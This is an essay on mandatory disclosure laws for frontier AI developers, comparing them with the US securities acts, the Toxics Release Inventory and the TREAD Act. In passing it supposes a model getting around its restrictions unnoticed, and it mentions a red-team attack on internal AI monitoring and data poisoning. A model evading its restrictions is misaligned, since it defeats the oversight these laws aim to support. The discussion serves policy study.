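# Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI training and safety testing: what the laws are for and what survives the bargaining over them

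## What AI developers know, who else needs it, and the parts of a disclosure law

Mandatory disclosure laws require developers of frontier AI models to report how they train and test those models and what goes wrong. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and several US state laws define it as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A pure disclosure law lets a developer build and release what it likes, as long as it makes the required reports. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have been writing disclosure requirements since 2023, and some are now in force, including those in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

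Disclosure duties respond to the fact that AI developers know more about their models than others do. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them.

### What only the developer knows

To train a large model, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They do this by making the model predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The developer knows when training began, how many operations it took and how well the model was predicting by the end, while outsiders mostly have to guess. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that outsiders generally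 overestimate how much computing goes into them. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Developers usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that publishing it had a downside. Other measurements of training are about as scarce. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text, in reply to a similar curve from OpenAI the month before, and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

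Developers also know where their training data came from. They may have crawled it from the web, licensed it from a vendor or paid people to produce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists questions that depend on the source: whether an exclusive license shuts out competitors, whether the data contains child sexual abuse material, whether someone could have poisoned it, and whether copyright holders consented. A group of scholars wrote the report after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked them for advice in September 2024. It relies on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how open they are. In 2024, 14 major developers averaged 32 percent for openness about how they sourced their data.

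Test results are easier to get, because developers publish many of them in the transparency report that accompanies a release. Readers also need to know how long outside testers had the model, how much access they had, and whether the developer paid them, but they may not be told. Developers' safeguards are less clear. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether leading developers monitor their own staff for theft of a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy.

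Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is even harder for outsiders to see. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It learned of three unreleased models whose training runs had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A transparency report written at release comes too late to show any of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions an outsider would want answered, including how long the models work without human direction and what share of the changes to the training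 process a human expert reviews.

The first evidence of an incident is often in the company's own logs. If a model gets around its restrictions without doing visible damage, the developer can easily keep quiet about it, whereas an airline cannot hide a crash.

### Counting a training run

So many rules turn on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that the arithmetic is worth seeing once. The usual approximation goes back to a 2020 paper by the same Jared Kaplan and colleagues:

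C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two passes through the network, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, in which the chips work out how to change each parameter, takes about 4.

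Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in the state laws.

The formula's shortcuts matter for runs close to that line. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the formula with a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and got totals 12 to 20 percent higher. A run that the formula puts at 9 × 10^25 could therefore come out at 1.08 × 10^26, so its developer would want to know which count the statute uses. N can also be miscounted, because it stands for the parameters active on each token, and many large models send each token through only part of the network. If only a tenth of the trillion parameters in the example above were active, the same number of tokens would give a total of 10^25.

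The formula also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model generates answers and learns from how good they are. By the method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each generated token takes about 10 operations per parameter: 2 for the forward pass that produces it, 2 for a reference copy of the model to assess it, and 6 for a full training step. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later training and on data generated by other models, and the rules often leave out the computing used for these.

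### What disclosure is for

Legislators tend to give several reasons for these laws in one breath, and the reasons do not call for the same document.

Buyers and investors need information that helps them choose. A hospital comparing two models wants a short, standard statement of uses, limits and known failures; raw test logs would not help. An investor wants to hear promptly of anything that affects the company's value. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so no outsider can confirm the delay. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

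Government needs more technical evidence, gathered over a longer period, on which to base later rules. Bommasani and colleagues argue that officials who know what developers actually do about safety can judge whether the state should do more and can better target a small enforcement budget. For this, an agency wants the same measurements from every developer, in the same form, every year. If four of five developers report weak results on the same safeguard test, the case for a general rule is much stronger than if one does. The agency can keep most of the detail confidential.

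An early warning must quickly reach someone who can act on it. Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen both the private and public versions of the company's August risk report, and thought that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's review came out on November 5, nearly four months after the models it assessed. To serve as a warning, details of unreleased models would have to reach an official within days.

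Anyone can read a developer's safety framework, which says how the developer will identify, test for and reduce catastrophic risks. But outsiders can hold the developer to it only if its commitments are precise enough to show when one has been broken, and if someone is able to notice. The commitments often lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that three of twelve developers committed to publishing risk assessments on a continuing basis, while most only listed the kinds of risk in scope. Some outsiders are able to check developers' claims. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it drew on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

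Some disclosure exists so that other people can enforce their rights. A novelist who suspects a developer of training on pirated copies needs to know which books the developer used, and a public summary that lists only "books" gives little basis for a lawsuit. Disclosure for this purpose is useful when it identifies individual works and goes to the rights holder or a court.

Disclosure may also change companies' conduct without lawsuits, because managers dislike looking worse than their rivals. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to improve their internal practices to seem best in class. For this to work, the figures must be public and comparable, but they need not be very detailed. So far, public ranking has apparently not made companies more open. Average scores on the Stanford index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025 (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Transparency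 is it Anyway?*), although Stanford also revised its indicators in between.

Smith and colleagues also asked 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers how well current transparency practices met their needs. Of these, 28 percent of the users, 53 percent of the builders and 49 percent of the policymakers answered "very well" (the policymakers came mostly through the researchers' own contacts, so their figure is shaky). The usual remedy is layered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside reviewers through secure channels. Bommasani and colleagues emphasize the public layer more, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a harm.

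### The parts a drafter can vary

Having settled on an aim, a drafter still has seven things to decide.

- Who is covered. A threshold can rest on the developer's size, the cost or compute of training, a model's test results, or its number of users. Bommasani and colleagues point out that these become known at different times: a developer can estimate compute before training, has test results only afterward and learns of the impact only after release. A duty to give notice before a training run therefore cannot depend on test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter, to trigger notification and closer scrutiny. The filter is wearing out, however. McCandlish said that a line at 10^26 alone could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has suggested 10^25 since June 2026.
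- What the developer must disclose. It may be a document, such as a safety framework or a training-data summary, or a number, or an event. Events need definitions, and Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow one, because broad definitions have drowned regulators in other fields in noise.
- To whom. Companies will tell an agency in confidence what they would never publish, but then everyone else has to trust the agency.
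- When. The choices include before training, at release, every quarter, and within days or hours of an incident. Release is a poor trigger for a model that does much of its work inside the company first.
- What the developer may redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and a statute could grant readers the same courtesy. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced the statement.
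- Who checks. Possibly nobody. Otherwise an agency, an independent auditor, employees with whistleblower protection, or outside researchers, whom developers' terms of service often forbid to do safety research. Checking does find things: Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.
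- What a breach costs. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and far less for the leading developers. Lawsuits by investors or rights holders can cost more, and so can an order to stop.

A lobbyist can strip a disclosure duty of most of its effect while leaving the section headed "transparency" in the bill, by persuading legislators to raise the threshold, let developers redact at their discretion and remove the audit.

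### The case for disclosure and the case against

The California report argues largely from history. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while funding public statements that stressed uncertainty. Oil companies modeled global warming accurately but told the public that the science was speculative. In both industries, the evidence existed decades before governments could use it, and frontier AI developers now hold the same kind of advantage. Bommasani and colleagues also believe that the AI industry is not yet at the Pareto frontier, the point where it could not be more open without sacrificing some security, privacy or trade secrets. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and they lose little by publishing what their competitors already know.

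That seems right for safety frameworks and test conditions. It is much less convincing for the pace of internal research, where METR learned most from the facts that Anthropic thought would most help its rivals. Bommasani and colleagues would have developers give such material to the government in confidence. They also describe transparency as a means that often falls short without independent verification, and they take seriously the charge of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

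*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, sets out the best-known general theory of disclosure. It compares eighteen disclosure policies and defends what it calls targeted transparency, in which the state makes organizations publish standardized, comparable facts about specific products or practices for a defined public purpose. When this works, people notice the information and act differently, and the organization notices their response and changes its practices. If any of these steps fails, the policy has no effect, so the facts must fit into decisions that people are already making. A favorite example in the book is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade in the window since the late 1990s. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, and a restaurant with a C loses customers until its kitchen improves.

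Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, think such successes are rare. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they review loan papers, medical consent forms and online terms of service and conclude that mandated disclosure mostly fails. People don't read the forms and wouldn't understand them if they did, and many don't want to make decisions that way. Every new form also competes with the old ones for people's attention, and simplifying the forms doesn't help much when the subject is complicated. Meanwhile, the legislature believes it has dealt with the problem. Smith and colleagues report a similar overload when non-technical users face dense information about AI models.

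The objection is strong against anything a chatbot user is supposed to read, but weaker against most of the duties in frontier AI laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are writing about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, whereas a risk assessment goes to agencies, auditors, journalists and rival engineers. METR reviews risk reports professionally and can say in public that an argument fails. But METR needed access as well as expertise. It could compare Anthropic's August report with the private version because the company had handed that version over, and an equally expert reader with only the public text would have had little basis for judging it. A law that produces documents for experts is open to the same objection if it doesn't give any expert access, time or a reason to read them.

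### Why disclosure is so often what passes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each stand to gain a little: in a large group, everyone can leave the work to someone else. Frontier AI fits this pattern closely. Belfield puts the number of companies that governance could focus on at five to ten. Every clause will affect each of them, while the law protects hundreds of millions of people, most of whom will never hear of it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for laws like this, which have concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. They pass when a determined advocate, often helped by a scandal or a disaster, can hold the public's attention for long enough. The companies' lawyers keep working on the law after the public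 has lost interest.

Under those conditions, disclosure is the natural fallback. Companies that would fight a licensing rule may accept a duty to publish, and legislators can vote for it without settling how safe a model has to be. Companies and legislators can then bargain over the disclosure as well. The first US regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the pack, and Bommasani and colleagues recount that the companies had lobbied for it to avoid something stronger. California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53, built mainly around disclosure, became law a year later. Such compromises can become stronger over time. Fung, Graham and Weil found that some disclosure systems grew broader and more accurate over the decades, usually where organized users or their advocates kept pressing for better information, while others decayed.

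## The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934

The US rules on what companies must tell investors are the best-known example of a disclosure system that grew over time. They have lasted more than ninety years, although Wall Street persuaded Congress to soften them after one year. Some of the reformers behind them thought they were too weak from the start.

### Merit review or disclosure

Before 1933 the states regulated the sale of securities (stocks, bonds and similar investments). Kansas passed the first comprehensive law in 1911, and most other states followed. People called these "blue sky" laws, after promoters who would supposedly sell shares in the sky. The Kansas bank commissioner could bar an offering that, in the commissioner's judgment, did not promise a fair return. Lawyers call it merit review when an official decides whether an investment is good enough to sell. But state officials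 had little power over promoters who sold by mail from outside the state.

Between September 1929 and July 1932 the Dow Jones stock index lost almost nine-tenths of its value. In February 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, counsel to the Senate banking committee, questioned the executives of National City Bank in public. The bank's securities arm had sold $90 million of Peruvian bonds without telling buyers that its own staff were reporting that Peru was a bad risk. Peru defaulted in 1931. According to Time's *Caveat Venditor*, a Commerce Department expert told the House in spring 1933 that half of the $50 billion of securities sold in the US over thirteen years were "undesirable or worthless".

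President Roosevelt's first securities bill came from Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Sellers would have had to register each issue with the FTC and supply facts about it under oath. The FTC could then revoke the registration for fraud, insolvency, dishonest advertising or "unsound business principles". The last ground amounted to merit review by a federal agency. Time traced the bill to Britain's Companies Act, while the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* traces it to the blue sky laws. Both accounts are probably partly right, since NAB Reports, a broadcasters' bulletin, noted in explaining what appears to be the same bill that the British act had no power of revocation.

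The bill fitted badly with Roosevelt's message to Congress. He wanted to put "the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller", and said that the government should do nothing that people could take as approval of a security. If an agency strikes out unsound businesses, buyers will naturally assume that the rest are sound.

Congress found Thompson's bill too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Sam Rayburn, the Texas congressman in charge of it, asked for an alternative. James Landis, a young Harvard law professor, and two lawyers, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, drafted one in a Washington hotel in April. Their draft dropped the test of business soundness, so a company could sell a terrible investment if it described the investment accurately, but it made false descriptions very expensive. The *Securities Act of 1933* became law on May 27, less than two months after Roosevelt's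 message. The SEC Historical Society thinks the speed of its passage caught business off guard.

### How the 1933 Act worked

A company that wanted to sell $10 million of bonds to the public across state lines first had to file a registration statement with the FTC and pay a fee of 0.01 percent, or $1,000. The company's top executive, financial and accounting officers and a majority of its board had to sign the statement, which anyone could read.

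Schedule A, at the end of the Act, listed 32 items that the registration statement had to contain. The company had to describe its business and its capital, explain how it would use the money, and state what it was paying its underwriters, the investment banks that buy an issue to resell it. It also had to provide a balance sheet and three years of profit figures, certified by an independent accountant. The company needed written consent from accountants, engineers and appraisers before citing their work. The FTC could add items, or drop some for a whole class of companies.

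The company then had to wait twenty days before it could sell the bonds. If it amended the statement, the twenty days began again unless the FTC agreed otherwise. The FTC could delay the registration if the statement was incomplete or inaccurate on its face. Otherwise the registration took effect automatically, without FTC approval, so a slow or understaffed agency could not block an issue by doing nothing. If the FTC later found a false statement or a material omission, it could issue a stop order, which suspended the registration until the company corrected the statement.

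The Act exempted government and bank securities, among others, as well as sales that involved no public offering. The FTC could also exempt issues of up to $100,000.

Section 11 gave the Act most of its force by letting buyers sue over a false registration statement without having to show that they had read it. They could sue the company, its directors and chief officers, the underwriters, and the experts who had certified parts of the statement. Everyone except the company had a defense if they had taken reasonable care and reasonably believed the statement was true.

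Landis, in *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified* (1934), explained how the Act calculated damages, using the example of a bond first offered at $100. One buyer pays $75 for it on the market and another pays $125, and both later sell at $60. The first can recover the full $15 loss. The second loses $65 but can recover only $40, because the Act doesn't count anything paid above the offering price.

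Damages could also far exceed the harm a false statement had done. In another of Landis's examples, a careless error makes a bond worth $90 appear to be worth $100. The price then falls to $30 for unrelated reasons. Someone who bought at $100 and sold at $30 could recover the full $70. Landis defended this as a deliberate deterrent, because ordinary damages and the criminal law had not stopped bankers from concealing information. He was by then a member of the FTC and had seen companies, including some that Wall Street considered respectable, admit unpleasant facts only under threat of a stop order.

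### What Wall Street won in 1934

The Securities Act covered new issues, so Cohen and Corcoran drafted a second bill to deal with shares already trading. It reached Congress in February 1934 and would have regulated the stock exchanges. Business was ready this time. Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, organized a huge letter-writing campaign, while the exchange introduced reforms to head off the bill. Companies also complained that the 1933 Act was slowing the recovery by making it so hard to raise money. Landis was unimpressed, and suspected that lawyers would play down the Act's liabilities if the bond market were booming.

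Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in June 1934. The Act greatly extended disclosure by requiring companies listed on an exchange to register their securities and file annual and other periodic reports. The exchanges won their biggest concessions on trading practices. Early drafts had banned some of these practices outright, but the final Act left them for later study.

Business also won changes to section 11, which Congress made in a separate part of the same Act. Most are still in the section's text, which OpenJurist's *15 USC 77k* and Justia reproduce.

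| | 1933 | From June 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Care expected of directors, underwriters and experts | That of a fiduciary, a person entrusted with other people's interests | That of a prudent person managing their own property |
| Must buyers prove they relied on the statement? | No | Only if they bought after the company had published a further year of earnings |
| Losses with other causes | Buyers could recover them | Buyers could not, if the defendant proved the other cause |
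| Most that one underwriter could owe | In theory, the price of the whole issue | Usually, the price of the securities it had underwritten |
| Time limit for suing | Two years after discovery, ten at most | One year after discovery, three at most |

The new standard of care was perhaps the smallest of these concessions, because Landis had already interpreted the fiduciary standard as the care that prudent people take in their own affairs. The rule on losses from other causes mattered far more. If the defendants in Landis's example could prove that $60 of the $70 loss had nothing to do with the error, they would now owe $10.

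The fight over reliance went better for the reformers. William O. Douglas (1934), then a law professor at Yale, warned a congressman in May that a proposed amendment would make investors prove they had relied on a false statement, which would be "all but impossible" for most of them. Investors would usually not see the statement themselves, but their advisers would, and so would other buyers, whose trades set the market price. Congress settled on a narrower rule. Buyers had to prove reliance only after a further year of earnings was available, and even then they did not have to show that they had read the statement.

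The U.S. Congress (1934) also barred the authorities from using the Exchange Act to demand trade secrets. A company could object to the publication of anything else it filed, and the regulator could then publish the material only if it judged publication to be in the public interest. Congress made it illegal to tell investors that the regulator had approved a security, again rejecting merit review.

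The last big concession was over who would enforce the two laws. Senator Carter Glass thought that the FTC had been too harsh and proposed a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to administer both. He also wanted to keep the Federal Reserve Board away from "stock market gambling", according to *Securities Regulation*, an encyclopedia article. Business backed the proposal, hoping for more say at the new agency, and Landis resisted it because business might get that say. Time reported that summer that Wall Street was lobbying for one of its own people to get one of the agency's five seats.

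Roosevelt made Joseph Kennedy, a wealthy former speculator, the chairman, but also appointed Landis and Pecora. When Roosevelt signed the Act, Pecora had said that its worth would depend on the people who administered it (Henriques, 2023, *Taming the Street*). Business had helped to create an agency devoted to securities, and two of the reformers soon led it. Landis succeeded Kennedy in 1935, and Douglas became chairman in 1937.

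### Why the rules lasted

Douglas expected little of the 1933 Act. In the same letter to the congressman, he complained that "telling suckers the truth about bum securities is not going to protect them." He wanted the regulator to be able to keep some securities off the market. Eighty years later, Ben-Shahar and Schneider made much the same point about disclosure to ordinary readers.

But Douglas's own argument about reliance suggests why disclosure could still work. Small investors did not have to read the filings as long as professionals did. Analysts, lenders and fund managers make money by spotting a weak balance sheet before others do, and their trades move the price that everyone pays. In Fung, Graham and Weil's terms, the information fits into decisions people already make. Investors are also rich and well organized, and they would miss the reports if Congress abolished them.

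Accountants have their own reason to support the system, since it gives them paid work every year. A company can still pressure its auditor, but buyers can sue the auditor over the figures it certifies, which gives it some reason to resist.

Private lawsuits let investors enforce the rules even when the regulator has too little money or interest to do so. Courts took until 1968 to show how demanding section 11 could be. That year, a federal court in New York held the directors, underwriters and auditor of BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, liable because they had not checked its registration statement properly. Twenty years later, in *Basic v. Levinson*, a case about a different antifraud provision, the Supreme Court accepted much of what Douglas had argued about prices. It held that investors could generally rely on the market price to reflect public statements, so they did not each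 have to prove that a false statement had influenced them.

In 1964 Congress extended the periodic reporting requirement to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange. The extension first covered companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, and the shareholder minimum later fell to 500. Before 1964, a company could avoid the reports by staying off the exchanges. Companies that already had to file had no reason to defend that loophole for their competitors.

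### Whether investors gained

For decades economists doubted that the system had helped anyone, and its survival does not prove that it did. George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) compared large new stock issues from 1923–1928 with others from 1949–1955, measuring how each did against the market over five years. After one year, the average issue in both periods was worth about 82 percent of an equal investment in the market as a whole. After five years, the figures were about 58 percent for the 1920s and 70 percent for the later period. The difference between the periods was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years, and Stigler concluded that the SEC had done little for buyers of new issues.

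Stigler's numbers are more favorable to the laws than that conclusion suggests. The later issues did better in four of the five years, and their results varied much less. Stigler suspected that regulation had just kept riskier companies out of the market. The comparison cannot show whether he was right, because a depression and a world war separate the two groups and much besides the law had changed.

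George Benston (1973), in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*, compared two groups of New York Stock Exchange companies over the same period: the roughly 62 percent that had published their sales figures before the 1934 Act required it, and the 38 percent that had not. If the new figures were valuable, the shares of the second group should have behaved differently once the Act forced those companies to publish. Benston found no significant difference. This is decent evidence that investors learned little from the sales figures, but weaker evidence against the Act as a whole, because both groups became subject to the SEC and to heavier penalties for false reports at the same time. Daines and Jones (2012), in a draft paper, *Truth or Consequences*, also used companies' earlier disclosure policies, to study bid-ask spreads, the gap between what dealers charge for a share and what they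 pay for it. The gap tends to widen when dealers fear that other traders know more than they do. Daines and Jones could not identify any newly required disclosure that had made a difference.

Results for new issues look better. Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, reasoned that disclosure should matter most where investors had found it hardest to learn about a company, and so separated new companies from established ones and the New York exchange from smaller markets. Before the Act, investors priced issues sensibly on average where information was easy to get. After it, abnormal returns, the part of an issue's return not explained by the general market, varied much less. Simon treats these returns as investors' forecasting errors, so the narrower spread would mean that buyers had a better idea of what they were getting. Stigler's alternative explanation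 still applies, since the spread would also shrink if the riskiest companies stopped selling to the public.

The 1964 extension allows a better test because it changed the rules for over-the-counter companies, while listed companies had already been filing reports for thirty years. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that the most affected companies gained about 3.5 percent in abnormal returns in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the law's first proposal and its taking effect, they gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent relative to comparable listed companies. Investors evidently valued the law, but some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders. The amendments also brought rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so disclosure may not explain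 the whole gain.

### Who else gained

Mahoney (2001), in *The Political Economy of the Securities Act of 1933*, doubts that "full disclosure" is a good description of the 1933 Act. Many of its detailed provisions forbid companies and underwriters to communicate with investors about an upcoming issue at certain times or in certain media. In the 1920s, the banks that managed an issue used contracts to restrict how dealers sold it to the public. By the end of the decade they were struggling to enforce these contracts, and the Act made the same restrictions law. In Mahoney's view, this reduced competition among investment banks and protected specialized wholesale and retail firms from integrated firms that did both jobs. Mahoney told the University of Virginia School of Law that scholars had long considered the Act an exception to the theory that regulation tends to serve the regulated industry.

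Robertson (2020) gives the standard and more innocent explanation for the silence, which is that companies would otherwise "condition the market" by putting out good news to push up the price before investors had the full facts. Mahoney's account, if it is about motives, fits the politics of 1933 and 1934 badly, because bankers had little time to shape the first Act and spent the following year trying to weaken it. It is also hard to tell how much the Securities Act contributed to the effects Mahoney describes, because the Banking Act of June 1933 separately forced commercial banks to give up their securities arms, which included some of the largest integrated firms. Still, a law that its drafters meant for investors can end up protecting established firms, which then have a reason to keep it.

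The limits on offers proved easier to change than the reporting requirements. In 1954 Congress let underwriters make written offers during the waiting period, though they still could not complete sales. Forer considered the changes minor and technical in *A Comment on the Amendments to the Federal Securities Acts*, and companies still had to file the registration statement.

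## Three safety disclosure laws: toxic emissions, car defects and drug trials

Investors and their advisers earn money by reading company filings, which helps explain why the securities laws have lasted. Few people can make a living from reading safety reports, but Congress has passed several laws that require them, usually after a disaster or a scandal. Three of these laws cover much the same kinds of information as AI disclosure laws. The Toxics Release Inventory makes factories publish the quantities of toxic chemicals they release, the TREAD Act makes car companies report incidents, and the FDA Amendments Act makes the organizations behind drug and device trials publish test results.

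### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, poisonous gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Eight months later, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to the hospital. Most Americans who lived near such plants had no way to find out which chemicals the plants held or how much of them escaped. Labor unions and environmental groups had already won "right-to-know" laws in some states. Their allies in Congress tried to add a national version to a bill renewing Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites.

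In July 1985 the House Commerce Committee approved a Superfund bill that Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, called "one of the best sweetheart deals ever produced" for the oil and chemical industries, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. By December the bill provided for disclosure of about 400 extremely toxic chemicals of the kind that could cause another disaster like Bhopal. Two Democrats, Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski, proposed an amendment to add routine emissions of chemicals that harm people over many years, such as those that cause cancer. The House accepted it by 212 votes to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Superfund*.

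The amendment applied to businesses of all types, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*, but the law Congress passed in October 1986 covered only manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. Power plants and mines, which include some of the largest sources of toxic emissions, did not have to report until 1998.

A plant must file an annual form for each listed chemical that it makes or processes in quantities above 25,000 pounds a year, or uses in other ways in quantities above 10,000 pounds. The list originally had a little over 300 chemicals. On the form, the plant reports how many pounds of the chemical it released into the air, water and land and how many it shipped elsewhere as waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the forms into a public database. A company can ask to keep a chemical's identity secret, but it has to justify the request.

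The most valuable concession to industry was probably that plants don't have to do any new monitoring. A plant can report using the monitoring data it already has, or a reasonable estimate if it has none. The reporting thresholds are also based on how much of a chemical a plant uses, not how much it releases. A plant that cleans its machines with 12,000 pounds of solvent and loses 2,000 pounds to the air has to report, while one that uses 9,500 pounds and loses all of it does not.

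The EPA published the first national figures on toxic emissions in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures were released. This was a small loss for a large company, but investors had evidently learned something from the figures. Benston could not show the same for the sales figures that companies published under the 1934 Act.

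Some managers acted before the public saw their companies' emissions figures. In 1988, after adding up its first figures, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. Across all manufacturing plants, reported emissions fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999. There are good reasons to think disclosure caused only part of this decline, though officials and campaigners often credit it with all of it.

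Ordinary pollution rules became stricter in the same years. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* linked oil refineries' reports to census data on the same plants and concluded that the drop in toxic releases might be a by-product of rules on other pollutants. A refinery that installs equipment to meet a limit on smog often releases less benzene too.

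Some of the reported decline may also not have been real. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. For some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large drops that companies had reported. The first digits of the reported figures for lead and nitric acid were also distributed oddly, which can be a sign that people invented or guessed the numbers. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear looked at Massachusetts plants that had stopped reporting because they had fallen below the reporting thresholds. These plants could account for up to 40 percent of the state's apparent decline, though many were presumably still releasing some chemicals.

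*Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) has better evidence that publicity matters. Its data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 show that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and reported lower ones. Managers may have responded to local newspapers by underreporting, so this does not settle whether actual emissions were lower. But newspapers did use the data, as did environmental groups, state officials and home buyers. After the 1998 expansion, house prices fell near the largest reporting polluters, though only within about half a mile.

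These users mattered when the EPA tried to cut the program back. Small businesses had complained about the paperwork, and in December 2006 the agency let many more plants file a short form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. It raised the limit for using the form from 500 pounds of waste containing the chemical per year to 5,000 pounds, of which a plant could release up to 2,000 into the environment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that the change would save the average plant less than $900 a year. Twelve states sued. The EPA had also considered collecting the reports only every other year, but dropped the idea after an outcry. In March 2009 Congress restored the old limits through a clause in a spending bill.

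### The TREAD Act

In August 2000 the tire maker Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at high speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, eventually counted 271 deaths linked to the tires. In 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm had told the agency about 21 tread failures, but it did not open an investigation. Ford had meanwhile replaced tires in Saudi Arabia and other countries without telling NHTSA, because US law did not require it to.

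Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act two months after the recall. Public Citizen, a consumer group, was among those pressing for tougher rules. Its president, Joan Claybrook, had once run NHTSA. Claybrook (2005) wrote in *NHTSA Stance on Early Warning Defect Information Subverts Public Records Law* that the data were meant to help investigators spot defects quickly and to alert drivers to problems with their own cars.

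Since 2003 large manufacturers have sent NHTSA quarterly "early warning" reports listing each claim that a defect killed or injured someone. For less serious matters, manufacturers mostly send totals by model, model year and component, such as 40 complaints about the steering of a 2005 sedan. These totals cover consumer complaints, property damage, warranty claims and field reports, in which the company's own staff or dealers describe a failure.

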